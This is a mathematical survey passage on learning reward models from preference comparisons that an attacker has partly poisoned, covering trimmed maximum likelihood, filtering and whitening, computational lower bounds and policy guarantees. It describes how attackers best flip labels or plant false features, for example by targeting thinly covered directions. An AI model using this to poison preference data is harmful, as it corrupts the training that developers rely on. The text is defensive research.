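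With binary labels, a smaller ε is enough to cause serious errors. If each comparison tests one feature by one unit, an attacker with ε = ξ/2 controls half of the labels on the rarest feature, enough to erase a unanimous preference. Mandal and colleagues require ξ to be at least 5ε in their theorem for comparisons. In the dataset where 100 of the 10,000 comparisons test the second feature, ξ is 0.01, so their condition allows up to 20 flips. Those 20 flips would lower the win rate to 53% and the fitted weight from 1 to 0.12. The theorem allows an error this large because it multiplies ε/ξ by large constants.

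The condition is also hard to meet when the reward model has many features. Since ξ is at most 4/d, a model with 4,096 features could meet it only if 19 or fewer of every 100,000 comparisons were poisoned.

The learned policy can still be good when the guarantee fails. A false weight on a feature does no harm if the available responses never differ in that feature. If they do differ, a learner that maximises the fitted reward may start to pursue the feature even if the target policy ignores it. Pessimism can prevent this by treating the poorly supported weight as unfavourable, but the known guarantees for pessimistic methods have a worse dependence on ε. Whether this is unavoidable is a separate question.

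### Does the argument survive when the signal is a comparison?

Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns a learner who observes a numerical reward for each option. Every reward in the proof is 0 or 1, and the attacker only changes one of these values to the other. The attack therefore doesn't rely on inserting enormous numbers, which a preference label does not allow.

A more serious difference is that a label depends only on the gap between two options, so the proof has to be rebuilt. Public chatbot leaderboards are a convenient setting. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) represents a vote between two chatbots as a vector with 1 for one chatbot, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Each chatbot is therefore a feature, and its weight is its skill score.

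If ten chatbots are compared in 10,000 votes, with two chatbots per vote, the one with the fewest votes appears in at most 2,000. Suppose the other nine are equally good. If the rarely compared chatbot scores 0.2 higher than they do, it wins 55% of its votes, and if it scores 0.2 lower, it wins 45%. In either case, flipping about 100 votes, or 1% of the data, brings its win rate to 50% and makes all ten chatbots look the same. A learner that must choose one to deploy will then lose at least 0.1 in score on average in one of the two cases. With M chatbots and a small poisoned share ε, the same reasoning gives a loss of about Mε. Learning from comparisons instead of rewards changes the constant but not the dependence on dimension.

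Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, prove a bound of this form for a learner who chooses each comparison after seeing the earlier results. Their attacker sees the chosen pair and the true label, and can only decide whether to flip it. Over T rounds with at most C flips, the learner's regret (the total reward it forgoes by not always choosing the best option) is in the worst case at least of the order of

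(d√T + dC)/κ,

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into win probabilities. If C = εT, dividing by T gives a permanent loss of order dε/κ per round.

The proof of the dC term uses d possible worlds. In each, a different option is good and the rest are equally poor. The attacker replaces the result with a coin toss in the first C comparisons that include the good option. Each round compares only two options, so after dC/4 rounds at least half of the options have appeared in fewer than C comparisons. If the good option is among them, the learner has seen only coin tosses and has lost reward in most rounds.

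*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives d√T + dC as the optimal regret in the corresponding problem with numerical rewards. The factor d also remains there, even though the learner can choose what to observe next.

Comparisons add the factor 1/κ. With numerical rewards, a given change in the average moves the estimate by the same amount wherever it starts. With comparisons, the shift depends on the starting win rate, because the Bradley–Terry curve is steep near 50% and flat near 100%. An effective rate of 10% moves an even match from a reward difference of 0 to −0.41, but it can reduce a difference of 3 to about 1.76. A strong preference is therefore hard to reverse, but corrupted labels can easily make it look weaker than it is.

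κ is tiny when rewards have a wide range. It can be as small as 0.0025 if the weight vector has length at most 3 and feature vectors have length at most 1. Di and colleagues' lower bound uses a curve whose slope is κ even for evenly matched options, so it does not settle whether the full 1/κ factor is unavoidable for Bradley–Terry learners. The bound for their improved algorithm for the Bradley–Terry curve still has 1/κ in its poisoning term, because the attacker can wait for a lopsided comparison before flipping a label.

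Both algorithms counter concentrated flips by giving a label less weight when its feature difference points in a direction with little earlier evidence. This caps how far C flips can move the estimate. For general curves, the regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if the learner knows a limit on the number of flips. The same rule also discounts honest labels in those directions. A learner can make up for that by collecting more comparisons, unless its dataset is fixed.

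## How accurately a reward can be recovered from poisoned comparisons

With good coverage, an attacker can't outweigh the honest labels in any direction with only a few flips. False labels still cause some error even in directions with many honest labels, and how much depends on the fitting method. Error here means the distance between the fitted weights θ̂ and the true weights θ*. The information-theoretic rate is the smallest error that any method could guarantee, even with unlimited computing time. The efficient rate is the smallest error that a known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Choosing a policy from the fitted reward adds further error.

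### A limit for every method

Suppose x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so it varies equally in every direction. Judges care about only one feature, and its weight is either a or −a, where a is small. If the weight is a, a response with z more of the feature wins with a probability of about 1/2 + az/4. An attacker can make the wins split evenly at every z by flipping a fraction a|z|/4 of the labels there. Since |z| averages 0.8, this requires flipping a fraction 0.2a of all labels. With ε = 1%, the attacker can therefore do this when a = 0.05. If the weight is −a, flipping labels in the opposite direction produces the same even splits. No method can distinguish the two cases, so every method, however slow, is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

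This limit is proportional to ε, and the attacker reaches it without changing the features. *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth* (Gao, 2017) uses a general version of the argument. No method can reliably separate two parameter values if the data distributions they produce are within ε/(1 − ε) of each other in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

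Gao also shows that a slow method can reach the limit when labels are numbers, as in ordinary linear regression. Each label y is then θ*·x plus noise with standard deviation τ. Gao's estimator picks the candidate θ with the greatest regression depth. To compute the depth of θ, it finds the share of data points for which u·x and the residual y − θ·x have the same sign, for each direction u, and takes the smallest share. For the true weights θ*, the share is about one half in every direction, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. Poisoning can change each share by at most about ε, so the error is on the order of τε.

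That figure measures errors in the predicted labels. For the weights, Gao's bound also divides by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance. This is milder than the ratio ε/ξ because Gaussian feature differences point in all directions instead of along one feature at a time.

Maximising depth requires searching all candidates and, for each one, all directions, and Gao gives no efficient way to do this. The method also cannot be applied directly to preference labels, because the residual of a yes-or-no label has the same sign for every candidate. For models with such labels, Awasthi and colleagues mention running tournaments among exponentially many candidates, which is just as impractical.

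### Trimmed maximum likelihood step by step

Trimmed maximum likelihood is a practical alternative. It chooses the weights together with the 1 − ε share of comparisons that those weights explain best. Finding the best combination is hard, but each half of the problem is easy once we fix the other. Awasthi and colleagues analyse an algorithm that alternates between them. For preference labels it works roughly as follows:

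1. Start with θ = 0.
2. Compute the probability of each label under the current θ, and set aside the least probable ones, up to a share of about ε.
3. Refit θ to the remaining comparisons by maximum likelihood, with a cap on its length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round raises the average log-likelihood by less than about ε².

The learner has to supply a value for ε. At θ = 0 every label has probability one half, so the first cut is arbitrary, and trimming becomes selective only after the first refit. The average log-likelihood starts at −0.69 and cannot exceed zero, so with ε = 1% the algorithm stops within about 7,000 rounds. Each round solves an ordinary logistic regression.

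The algorithm may stop before finding the best combination, since Awasthi and colleagues prove only that it reaches an approximate stationary point. At such a point, moving θ̂ towards θ* would raise the average log-likelihood of the comparisons that θ̂ explains best at a rate of order ε at most. If the rate were a larger number g, a step in that direction would raise the average by an amount proportional to g², and the algorithm would have continued.

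To see why such a point lies near the truth, let Δ be the distance from θ̂ to θ*, and split the kept comparisons into honest and poisoned ones. The log-likelihood of the honest comparisons increases towards θ* with a slope of about cΔ, where c is the Fisher information per comparison. The proof depends on coverage through c, which is small in thinly covered directions.

Trimming may have discarded the honest comparisons that favoured the move most. A property called resilience limits this loss when feature differences are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values along any direction are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution, up to a constant scale. Removing any ε share of such data changes their average by at most the order of ε√log(1/ε). For example, removing the top 1% of values from a standard Gaussian distribution lowers its mean by 0.027.

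The poisoned comparisons may push the estimate away from θ*. The slope they contribute is at most the size of their residuals times the size of their feature differences along the line from θ̂ to θ*. With numerical labels, trimming keeps the residuals small. A poisoned comparison is kept only if θ̂ fits it at least as well as the honest ones that the algorithm discarded, since otherwise swapping them would raise the likelihood. Sub-Gaussian tails limit the feature differences, because an attacker who changes only labels cannot change the features. Each factor is of order √(ε log(1/ε)), so the product is of order ε log(1/ε). At a stationary point, the slopes from the honest and poisoned comparisons nearly balance, so Δ is at most about ε log(1/ε)/c.

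Awasthi and colleagues obtain these rates for sub-Gaussian features when every direction has similar variance:

- For Gaussian regression, where labels are numbers with Gaussian noise, the error is of the order of τε log(1/ε).
- For a single yes-or-no label per comparison, it is ε log(1/ε).
- For m yes-or-no labels per comparison, it is ε√(log(m/ε) log(1/ε)/m).
- For Poisson regression, where labels are counts, it is ε exp(√log(1/ε)).

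All four are close to the limit of order ε, since the extra factors grow more slowly than any power of 1/ε. Under the formula for m labels, developers can lower the bound by having more annotators judge each pair. With ε = 1%, going from one judge per pair to five roughly halves the bound, from 0.046 to 0.024, because honest disagreement obscures a false result less. This assumes that the attacker still controls the results for only 1% of pairs. But if 1% of judges are dishonest and each pair gets five judges, about 5% of pairs include a dishonest judge.

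Mandal and colleagues adapt the algorithm to comparisons of trajectories and state the reward error as

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · (ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))),

where C is a constant and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor that depends on ε is the one from Poisson regression, although the labels are binary, because their proof uses weaker moment bounds. The factor exp(2L) reflects the flat ends of the Bradley–Terry curve. It is 7.4 for L = 1 and about 400 for L = 3. The last line of their proof also contains a term of order ε/ξ², which the stated bound absorbs into its constant. That is harmless if ξ is fixed, but with 4,096 features 1/ξ is at least 1,024, and the extra term can dominate.

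### What trimming adds when only the labels are false

The residual of a yes-or-no label never exceeds 1, whether or not the algorithm trims. So if the weights are bounded, the argument above also works for ordinary maximum likelihood and gives an error of order ε√log(1/ε). Ordinary maximum likelihood is close to the limit if the features are well behaved and the attacker cannot change them.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the true weights are zero, so every comparison is a toss-up, and an attacker with ε = 1% tries to make judges appear to dislike one feature. The attacker does best by flipping the comparisons in which the winner exceeded the loser by the most in that feature. With plenty of data, this moves the fitted weight by about 0.11, roughly twice the 0.05 error that no method can avoid. At ε = 0.1%, the two figures are 0.013 and 0.005. A better method could reduce the error here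 by a factor of two or three, but the error would still scale with the same power of ε.

This agrees with known results on regression. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) notes that clean features allow simple polynomial-time methods such as M-estimators, which include maximum likelihood. Regression on numerical labels still needs some protection, because a single extreme label can shift a least-squares fit arbitrarily far.

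Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) take a different approach to false labels in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. They add a correction δᵢ to the reward difference in each comparison i and penalize it by λ|δᵢ|. Only comparisons that strongly contradict the fitted reward receive a nonzero correction, which caps their influence. If s of the n labels are false, the bound on the squared reward error has a term proportional to s/n. With ε = s/n as the share of false labels, the bound on the error is therefore of order √ε, and it shrinks to zero only if ε does.

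The theorem sets λ = 1/n, which makes the best value of every correction δᵢ zero. The loss is an average over n comparisons, so raising one δᵢ by a small amount lowers the loss by less than 1/n of that amount but raises the penalty by exactly 1/n of it. The theorem is therefore a guarantee for ordinary maximum likelihood, although the practical algorithm can use a setting that allows nonzero corrections.

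Neither trimming nor corrections can reliably identify the false labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a learner who knows the true reward and must decide from one label whether the annotator reversed it. If there is a 50% chance of reversal, the lowest possible error rate is 1/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the true reward difference. This rate is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. The paper proves that the learner can classify all n labels correctly if every reward difference is somewhat larger than log n, which is 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons.

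When few labels are false, most suspicious-looking labels are honest. If an attacker reverses a random 1% of labels, only about 17% of the labels that contradict a reward difference of 3 are false, and the rest reflect ordinary disagreement. Trimming works by limiting the harm that the surviving false labels can do, but it also discards many honest labels.

### Whitening and filtering for false features

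An attacker who controls the features can make false comparisons much more influential. With 4,096 features of variance 1, a typical honest x has length 64, but its component along any given direction is only about 1. The attacker can insert comparisons of the same length that point entirely along one direction, giving each up to 64 times the usual influence in that direction. Checking the length of each x would not reveal them, and checking the labels may not help, because once θ̂ has moved far enough, it fits the false comparisons well.

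A small share of poisoned points cannot shift an average far without inflating the variance. For example, if 1% of the points are poisoned and lie 64 units from the mean in the same direction, they add 0.01 × 64², or about 41, to a variance that should be 1. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018) build on this principle in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*. Their filter finds the direction with the largest variance. If that variance is suspiciously large, there must be a distance beyond which the data contain more points than a Gaussian tail would. The filter discards the points beyond that distance, most of which are poisoned, and repeats the check.

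This requires the honest data to have a known variance in each direction, which whitening provides. Whitening multiplies every x by Σ^(−1/2), which stretches thinly covered directions and shrinks heavily covered ones so that all have variance 1. Awasthi and colleagues whiten the features, filter them and then run the trimming algorithm. Some poisoned comparisons survive the filter, but only those with unremarkable features. The resulting rates match those for label corruption, provided that Σ is known.

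If the learner computes Σ from tampered data, whitening hides the poisoned comparisons from the filter. These comparisons inflate the variance along their own direction, and whitening scales that variance back to 1 before the filter runs. Label corruption cannot cause this problem, because flipping labels leaves Σ unchanged.

Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore learn the covariance robustly first, which for Gaussian features takes about d²/ε² samples, compared with d/ε² for the regression itself. The additional samples do not need labels, so in preference learning they could be pairs of responses that nobody has judged. With 4,096 features and ε = 1%, learning the covariance takes about 170 billion samples and the regression about 40 million, ignoring logarithmic factors. A developer who generates all the response pairs and buys only the labels can skip the robust covariance step, because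 the attacker cannot alter the features.

The robust estimator that Mandal and colleagues use allows more general sub-Gaussian features, but the number of samples it needs is polynomial in dᵗ, where t is about log(1/ε). At ε = 1%, t is at least 4, so for d = 4,096, dᵗ is at least about 3 × 10¹⁴. The sample size in their main theorem for uniform coverage grows only linearly with d and leaves out the samples this estimator needs. Their guarantee against false features therefore needs many more samples than its error rate suggests.

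### Good coverage also needs light tails

Earlier efficient methods for the same models guaranteed only an error of √ε. Awasthi and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier methods' assumptions, which bounded a few moments of the features, such as the fourth or the eighth, instead of requiring sub-Gaussian tails. This difference in assumptions matters because covariance alone does not determine how well a dataset protects the learner, as the earlier comparison of two datasets with 100 features showed.

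When each comparison tests a single feature, the whitened component of x along any one feature is 10 in 1% of the comparisons and zero in the rest. Removing that 1% shifts the component's average by 0.1, which is √ε for ε = 0.01. When the feature differences are spread evenly across all directions, each whitened component is roughly Gaussian, and removing any 1% of the comparisons shifts its average by at most about 0.027.

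Coverage for robust learning therefore requires that the difference covariance have no small eigenvalues and that the variation in any direction not depend on a few extreme comparisons. A developer can check the second condition for a given direction by computing the share of variation that comes from the most extreme 1% of comparisons. This share is about 8% for a Gaussian and 100% in the dataset that tests one feature at a time. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues likewise note in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) that a bounded covariance alone is not enough for robust regression.

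Between these extremes, the power of ε depends on the tails. If only the fourth moment is bounded, the honest data may include an ε share of points at a distance of about ε^(−1/4), and removing them shifts the average by ε^(3/4). *Robust Linear Regression* (2020) shows that polynomial-time algorithms can reach the information-theoretic rate under assumptions of this kind. Its algorithm searches for a clean dataset using a system of polynomial equations. Each data point has a variable that is 1 if the algorithm keeps the point and 0 otherwise. A technique called sum-of-squares relaxes the system into a convex problem.

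The optimal rate requires that the tail bounds have simple algebraic proofs and that large noise not coincide too often with extreme features. Without the second condition, the rate is slightly worse. Adil and colleagues list the method's error as τε^(3/4) with about d² samples, compared with τ√ε for an earlier sum-of-squares method. Better algorithms have thus closed part of the gap between √ε and the best possible rate, but they need more data and computing time.

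### What efficient computation costs

The logarithm in the efficient rates could be a limitation of current algorithms or unavoidable for all fast ones. Most evidence on this question concerns statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages of chosen bounded functions over the data, each given with limited precision, and never individual data points. Most robust algorithms, including filters, can work this way. A lower bound for this class proves a limit on those algorithms and is strong evidence of one for others, but it doesn't rule out every fast method.

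*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) studies the simpler problem of estimating a Gaussian mean. An error of order ε is possible in principle, but the paper proves that no polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm can improve on ε√log(1/ε) under strong contamination. In the proof, the attack is hidden in one unknown direction, where the poisoned points make the low-order moments match those of a Gaussian. The data look exactly Gaussian in all other directions. An algorithm then has to estimate higher-order moments, which have about dᵏ entries for order k, or try exponentially many directions.

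The gap disappears in Huber's model, where the attacker can only add points and a polynomial-time algorithm achieves error of order ε. The logarithmic factor here therefore comes from the attacker's ability to remove honest data. That factor is small, about 2.1 at ε = 1%.

Regression may be much less accurate when the covariance is unknown. Diakonikolas and colleagues' regression paper proves that statistical-query algorithms with substantially fewer than d² samples cannot achieve an error below order √ε, although a slow method could reach order ε with about d samples. A learner that doesn't know the covariance can either use more data or accept an error that scales with a worse power of ε.

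Uneven coverage also increases either the error or the data and computation needed to avoid it. Let K be the condition number of the covariance, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Adil and colleagues give a fast algorithm that needs about d/ε⁴ samples and has an error of order τ√(εK), provided that εK is below some constant. The ten comparisons on detail and politeness have eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so K = 9. At ε = 1%, √(εK) is 0.3, compared with 0.1 for a perfectly balanced dataset. Methods that use d² samples can robustly whiten the data first, and their prediction error doesn't depend on K. Balanced features need no whitening, so diversity also saves computation and data.

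Adil and colleagues prove that statistical-query algorithms cannot do better than √(εK) without roughly d² samples. When εK is large, they give evidence that efficient methods need at least about min(dε²K², d²ε²) samples to do much better than guessing that all weights are zero. This evidence covers another broad class, algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data.

Neither hardness result is a strong constraint when the poisoned share ε is small and the reward is learned for a language model. The statistical-query bound divides d², where d is the number of features, by a factor that grows like e^(1/ε), up to a constant in the exponent. Adil and colleagues state that this bound is meaningful only if ε is at least on the order of 1/log d, which is 12% for 4,096 features. The low-degree result requires ε to be well above 1/√d, or 1.6%. Adil and colleagues also describe a 2025 algorithm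 that estimates the covariance well enough for whitening with little more than ε²d² + d samples. At ε = 1% and d = 4,096, ε²d² is about 1,700, less than d. The large gap may therefore not exist at these sizes, although rough whitening alone does not achieve the ε log(1/ε) rate.

| Problem | Any method | Efficient method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian average, strong contamination | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | A logarithm, proved for statistical-query algorithms |
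| Gaussian average, Huber's model | ε | ε | None |
| Regression, known covariance | τε | τε√log(1/ε) | A logarithm that no known efficient method removes |
| Regression, unknown covariance | τε with about d/ε² samples | τε log(1/ε) with about d²/ε² samples | A factor of d in data, or a power of ε; proved for statistical-query algorithms if ε is not too small |
| Logistic regression, false labels | ε | At most ε log(1/ε) | At most a logarithm; not proved necessary |

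The efficient rate for known covariance comes from a method based on Huber regression, which replaces the squared loss with one that grows only linearly for large residuals. Awasthi and colleagues report that this method's rate has a slightly better logarithmic factor than the rate for trimming.

Recent work on logistic regression and related models has mostly broadened the range of models covered. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) gives a near-linear-time algorithm for labels that depend on θ·x through a general curve that need not always rise. The algorithm tolerates heavy-tailed noise and strong contamination, with an error of order τ√ε. Under Gaussian noise and a curve that always rises, the known rate is τε log(1/ε), which the paper describes as optimal. The Bradley–Terry curve always rises and its labels cannot be extreme, so the paper's √ε rate reflects a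 harder problem than learning from comparisons.

### The rates at realistic poisoned shares

Setting every constant to 1 gives a rough sense of scale.

| Rate | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.010 | 0.001 | Limit for every method |
| ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.003 | Ordinary maximum likelihood with false labels and Gaussian features |
| ε log(1/ε) | 0.046 | 0.007 | Trimmed maximum likelihood, one label per comparison |
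| ε exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.014 | Trimmed Poisson regression; Mandal and colleagues' reward bound |
| ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.006 | Sum-of-squares regression with bounded fourth moments |
| √ε | 0.10 | 0.032 | Earlier efficient methods; unknown covariance with few samples |
| ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.18 | A policy guarantee under partial coverage |

At ε = 1%, the factor exp(√log(1/ε)) makes a nominally near-linear rate almost as large as √ε. The entry for ε^(3/4) is smaller than the one for ε log(1/ε), but the order reverses once ε falls below about 0.02%. Constants can easily outweigh these differences. Even for L = 1, the factor exp(2L) in Mandal and colleagues' bound is larger than the ratio of √ε to ε log(1/ε) at both poisoned shares.

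The power of ε matters most to a developer who tries to reduce the error by removing bad labels. To make the error ten times smaller, the developer must reduce the poisoned share ε by a factor of 10 if the error is proportional to ε, 100 if it is proportional to √ε, and 10,000 if it is proportional to the fourth root of ε.

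## Policy guarantees when every direction is covered

When the comparisons cover every direction, a small error in the reward causes only a small loss for the policy. Suppose every feature vector has length at most 1 and the fitted weights are a distance e from the true ones. The fitted reward of any response is then wrong by at most e. A policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at most 2e per decision, because the fitted reward may be up to e too high for the response it picks and up to e too low for the best one. If the reward error is of order ε, the policy's loss is too.

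Uniform coverage bounds the error in every direction. This argument requires such a bound because nobody knows in advance which responses the learned policy will favour.

### From a robust reward to a policy

Mandal and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025, describe their methods as the first with provable guarantees for learning a policy from corrupted comparisons. Under uniform coverage, the procedure is:

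1. Split the comparisons at random into three equal parts.
2. Use one part to estimate the difference covariance robustly.
3. Whiten and filter another part with that estimate, then fit the weights θ̂ by trimmed maximum likelihood.
4. Give the trajectories in the remaining part the rewards that θ̂ predicts, and run a corruption-robust planner on them.

A planner here is any offline reinforcement learning method, which learns a policy from recorded trajectories without collecting new ones. It doesn't need the preference labels, so step 4 doesn't use them.

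The theorem requires ξ ≥ 5ε and a number of comparisons of at least the order of H^(3/2)(d + log(1/δ))/ε², where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy then satisfies

gap ≤ f(ε) + 2C√(Hd) · (ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))).

The term f(ε) is the planner's error, or how far its policy falls short of the best one for the reward it was given. The rest is the bound on the reward error multiplied by 2√(Hd), a factor that converts error in the weights into loss of value.

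To prove this, Mandal and colleagues compare the true and fitted rewards twice, once for the best policy's value and once for the learned policy's. With H steps and separate weights for each step, the argument above bounds each difference by √H·e. The paper has √(Hd) because its lemma for the best policy's value allows feature vectors of length √d, although the paper caps their length at 1 when it defines the setting. With that cap, √H is enough, which makes the second term 64 times smaller when there are 4,096 features.

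The 5 in the condition comes from the curvature of the likelihood, which determines how strongly the honest labels constrain the estimate. The attacker and the trimming step can together remove a share 2ε of the honest comparisons, possibly the ones that were informative about the least-covered direction. In the proof, this lowers the curvature in that direction from a multiple of ξ/4 to the same multiple of (ξ/4 − ε). At ξ = 5ε, a fifth of the original curvature remains.

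When the data cover every direction, spreading them unevenly raises the multiplier 1/ξ but leaves the power of ε essentially at 1. No method can improve on that power, because the lower bound for learning from recorded rewards is of order dHε. The dependence on d is also close to the best possible. If the data are spread as evenly as possible, 1/ξ is of order d, so the corrected reward term grows in proportion to dε, apart from the exponential factor.

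### Planning from poisoned trajectories

For the planner, Mandal and colleagues use robust least-squares value iteration, which Zhang and colleagues designed for data with recorded rewards. It assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which both the rewards and the probabilities of the next situation are linear in the features. The expected future reward is then linear in the features as well, so a regression can estimate it. The method works backwards:

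1. Split the data at random into H parts, one for each step.
2. For the last step, fit the reward to the features with a robust regression.
3. In each situation, choose the action with the highest fitted value.
4. Move back one step, fit the reward plus the value of the next situation, and repeat until the first step.

With enough data, the resulting gap is at most on the order of (σ + H)H²ε/ξ, where σ is the noise in the recorded rewards. In preference learning, the rewards come from the fitted model and have no noise, so the bound becomes H³ε/ξ.

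The powers of H have three causes. A regression's error grows with the spread of the quantity it predicts, and the future reward can be as large as H. The errors at the H steps also add up. The last factor comes from the worst case of the data split, in which every poisoned point lands in the same part and makes up a share Hε of it. This is very unlikely when a large dataset is split at random.

Collecting data as whole trajectories avoids the problem, because each trajectory supplies one data point for every step. Poisoning a share ε of the trajectories therefore poisons a share ε of each step's data. Nika and colleagues adopt this assumption for games with several agents, and their planning term grows with H² instead of H³. With ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1, ξ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1%, H²ε/ξ is 1, while H³ε/ξ is 10. A bound of 10 would be uninformative, because no policy could collect a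 total reward above 10.

The planner uses ε only to set a pessimism bonus, an amount subtracted from the value of poorly supported actions. With full coverage, Zhang and colleagues set this bonus to zero, so the planner does not need ε. The trimming step still does, because ε determines how many comparisons to discard. Overestimating ε is safe in theory. An attacker who poisons 0.5% of the data also stays within a budget of 1%, so the guarantee for 1% applies, provided ξ is large enough.

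For planning, Mandal and colleagues also impose a coverage condition on the matrix S, which is built from the sums of the two trajectories' features. They require S to satisfy the same lower bound as the difference covariance. When a language model answers a single prompt, there are no unknown transitions, and its developer can generate new responses and score them with the fitted reward. Poisoned comparisons then affect the policy only through the reward, and f(ε) reduces to the optimiser's ordinary error.

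### Where the exponential factor comes from

The factor exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))) has no counterpart in the ε log(1/ε) bound that Awasthi and colleagues proved for yes-or-no labels. The appendix to Mandal and colleagues' paper shows that the 2L and √log(1/(2δε)) terms have different origins.

The exp(2L) part comes from lopsided comparisons. For every comparison, the proof replaces the information factor p(1 − p), where p is the better response's chance of winning, with its smallest possible value. That value is at least e^(−R)/4, where R is the largest reward difference the model allows. The exp(2L) part takes R = 2L, which requires weights of length at most 1, but the algorithm caps their length only at √(Hd). For one step and 4,096 features, that cap allows a reward difference of 128.

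Real comparisons are usually far less lopsided. At the 84% win rate estimated earlier for InstructGPT's contractors, p(1 − p) is 0.13, about half its maximum. Near the true weights, such a dataset would lose a factor of about 2 instead of exp(2L), which is 7.4 even for L = 1.

The other part arises because the removal of honest comparisons disturbs a balance. At the true weights, the honest labels pull the estimate equally in all directions, so their average pull is zero. After the attacker and the trimming step have removed some of them, it no longer is. The proof bounds the change with the k-th moment of the pulls, which gives an expression proportional to

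ε · k · (1/(2δε))^(1/k).

Mandal and colleagues set k = √log(1/(2δε)), which produces the exponential. The expression is smallest at k = log(1/(2δε)), where it equals e · ε · log(1/(2δε)), the familiar logarithmic rate. At ε = 1% and δ = 5%, using this k instead lowers the multiplier of ε from 36 to 19, and the improvement grows as ε shrinks.

Even the logarithm is unnecessary in this setting. The theorem assumes bounded features, so removing a share 2ε of the vectors shifts their average by at most order ε. The remaining poisoned comparisons also have an effect of at most order ε, because their residuals never exceed 1 and the learner can discard any feature difference longer than the assumed bound. A length check followed by ordinary maximum likelihood therefore has a reward error of order exp(2L) · ε/ξ, with no whitening, filtering or trimming.

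Those steps can still be worthwhile. If the feature differences are spread evenly across all directions, Awasthi and colleagues' rates improve on ε/ξ by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The policy theorem doesn't reflect this improvement because it depends on coverage only through ξ.

### What the guarantee allows with 4,096 features

For a one-step problem with 4,096 features, the condition ξ ≥ 5ε allows at most 19 poisoned comparisons in 100,000, as worked out earlier. The proof that the trimming algorithm converges also uses the condition ξ ≥ ε log(1/ε), up to a constant. If that constant is 1, the limit falls to about 11 in 100,000.

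Longer trajectories lower this limit further. Mandal and colleagues represent a trajectory by joining the features of its H steps into one vector of Hd numbers, whose norm can be up to √H. Their definition of coverage multiplies ξ by that norm, so ξ can be at most 4/(d√H). With 100 steps, even the weaker condition, ξ ≥ 5ε, allows only about two poisoned comparisons in 100,000.

The bound can be uninformative even when the condition is met. If weights and features both have length at most 1, no policy can lose more than 2 in a one-step problem, so a bound above 2 rules nothing out. The table shows the largest poisoned share at which each version of the reward term is below 2, with 4,096 perfectly covered features, L = 1, δ = 5% and the unspecified constants set to 1.

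| Version of the reward term | Largest informative poisoned share |
|---|---|
| As stated | 1 in 40 million |
| With √H instead of √(Hd) | 1 in 370,000 |
| Also without exp(√log(1/(2δε))) | 13 in 100,000 |

Most of the theorem's weakness at this scale thus comes from steps in the proof that a more careful argument can avoid. The remaining limit of 13 in 100,000 is harder to remove because it follows from ε/ξ and the bound ξ ≤ 4/d. The real constants are probably well above 1, which would lower all three figures.

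When so small a share of labels is poisoned, noise from honest disagreement may matter more than the attack. The theorem requires about d/ε² comparisons, or about 100 billion at ε = 0.02%. With only 100,000 comparisons, this noise can add about eight times as much to the worst-case bound as 19 poisoned labels. A targeted attack can still do more harm than the noise does in the one direction it targets.

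### Fewer effective dimensions

The features of a large network are often strongly correlated, so the responses may vary mainly in a few dozen directions. This alone does not restore the guarantee, because uniform coverage depends on the smallest eigenvalue, which is far below 4/d when the variation is concentrated in a few directions.

The developer has to drop the directions that the data covers thinly and fit the reward on the rest. Suppose the i-th largest eigenvalue of the difference covariance is proportional to 1/i², and the eigenvalues add up to 4, the largest sum possible with features of length 1. The i-th eigenvalue is then about 2.43/i².

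| Directions kept | Smallest eigenvalue kept | Poisoned share allowed by ξ ≥ 5ε |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.00000014 | 0.000003% |
| 50 | 0.00097 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.068 | 1.4% |

If the developer keeps 50 directions of this uneven dataset, they can tolerate about the same poisoned share as if they kept all 4,096 directions of a perfectly even one. To tolerate a poisoned share of 1%, they could keep at most six directions.

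Dropping directions can cause a loss that more data cannot reduce. If the omitted features can raise or lower the true reward of a response by up to b, a policy that ignores them may lose up to 2b, even if the other weights are exactly right. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* gives some reason to hope that b is small, because it found that a small common set of preferences describes whole datasets well. But those preferences may not match the directions in which a network's features vary most. For example, truthfulness might account for little of the variation in the features but much of the reward.

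An attacker who changes only labels cannot influence which directions the developer keeps, but one who changes features can add up to 4ε to an eigenvalue. To be sure that honest comparisons contribute at least 5ε, the developer would have to keep only directions with a measured eigenvalue of at least 9ε. In the example, five directions meet this threshold at ε = 1%.

All of this is worst-case reasoning, and experiments might show that the damage is usually much smaller. Mandal and colleagues ran simulations in a large grid-world with linear rewards, but they call the results preliminary. They describe a test on language-model fine-tuning as interesting but challenging.

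### The same rate with several agents

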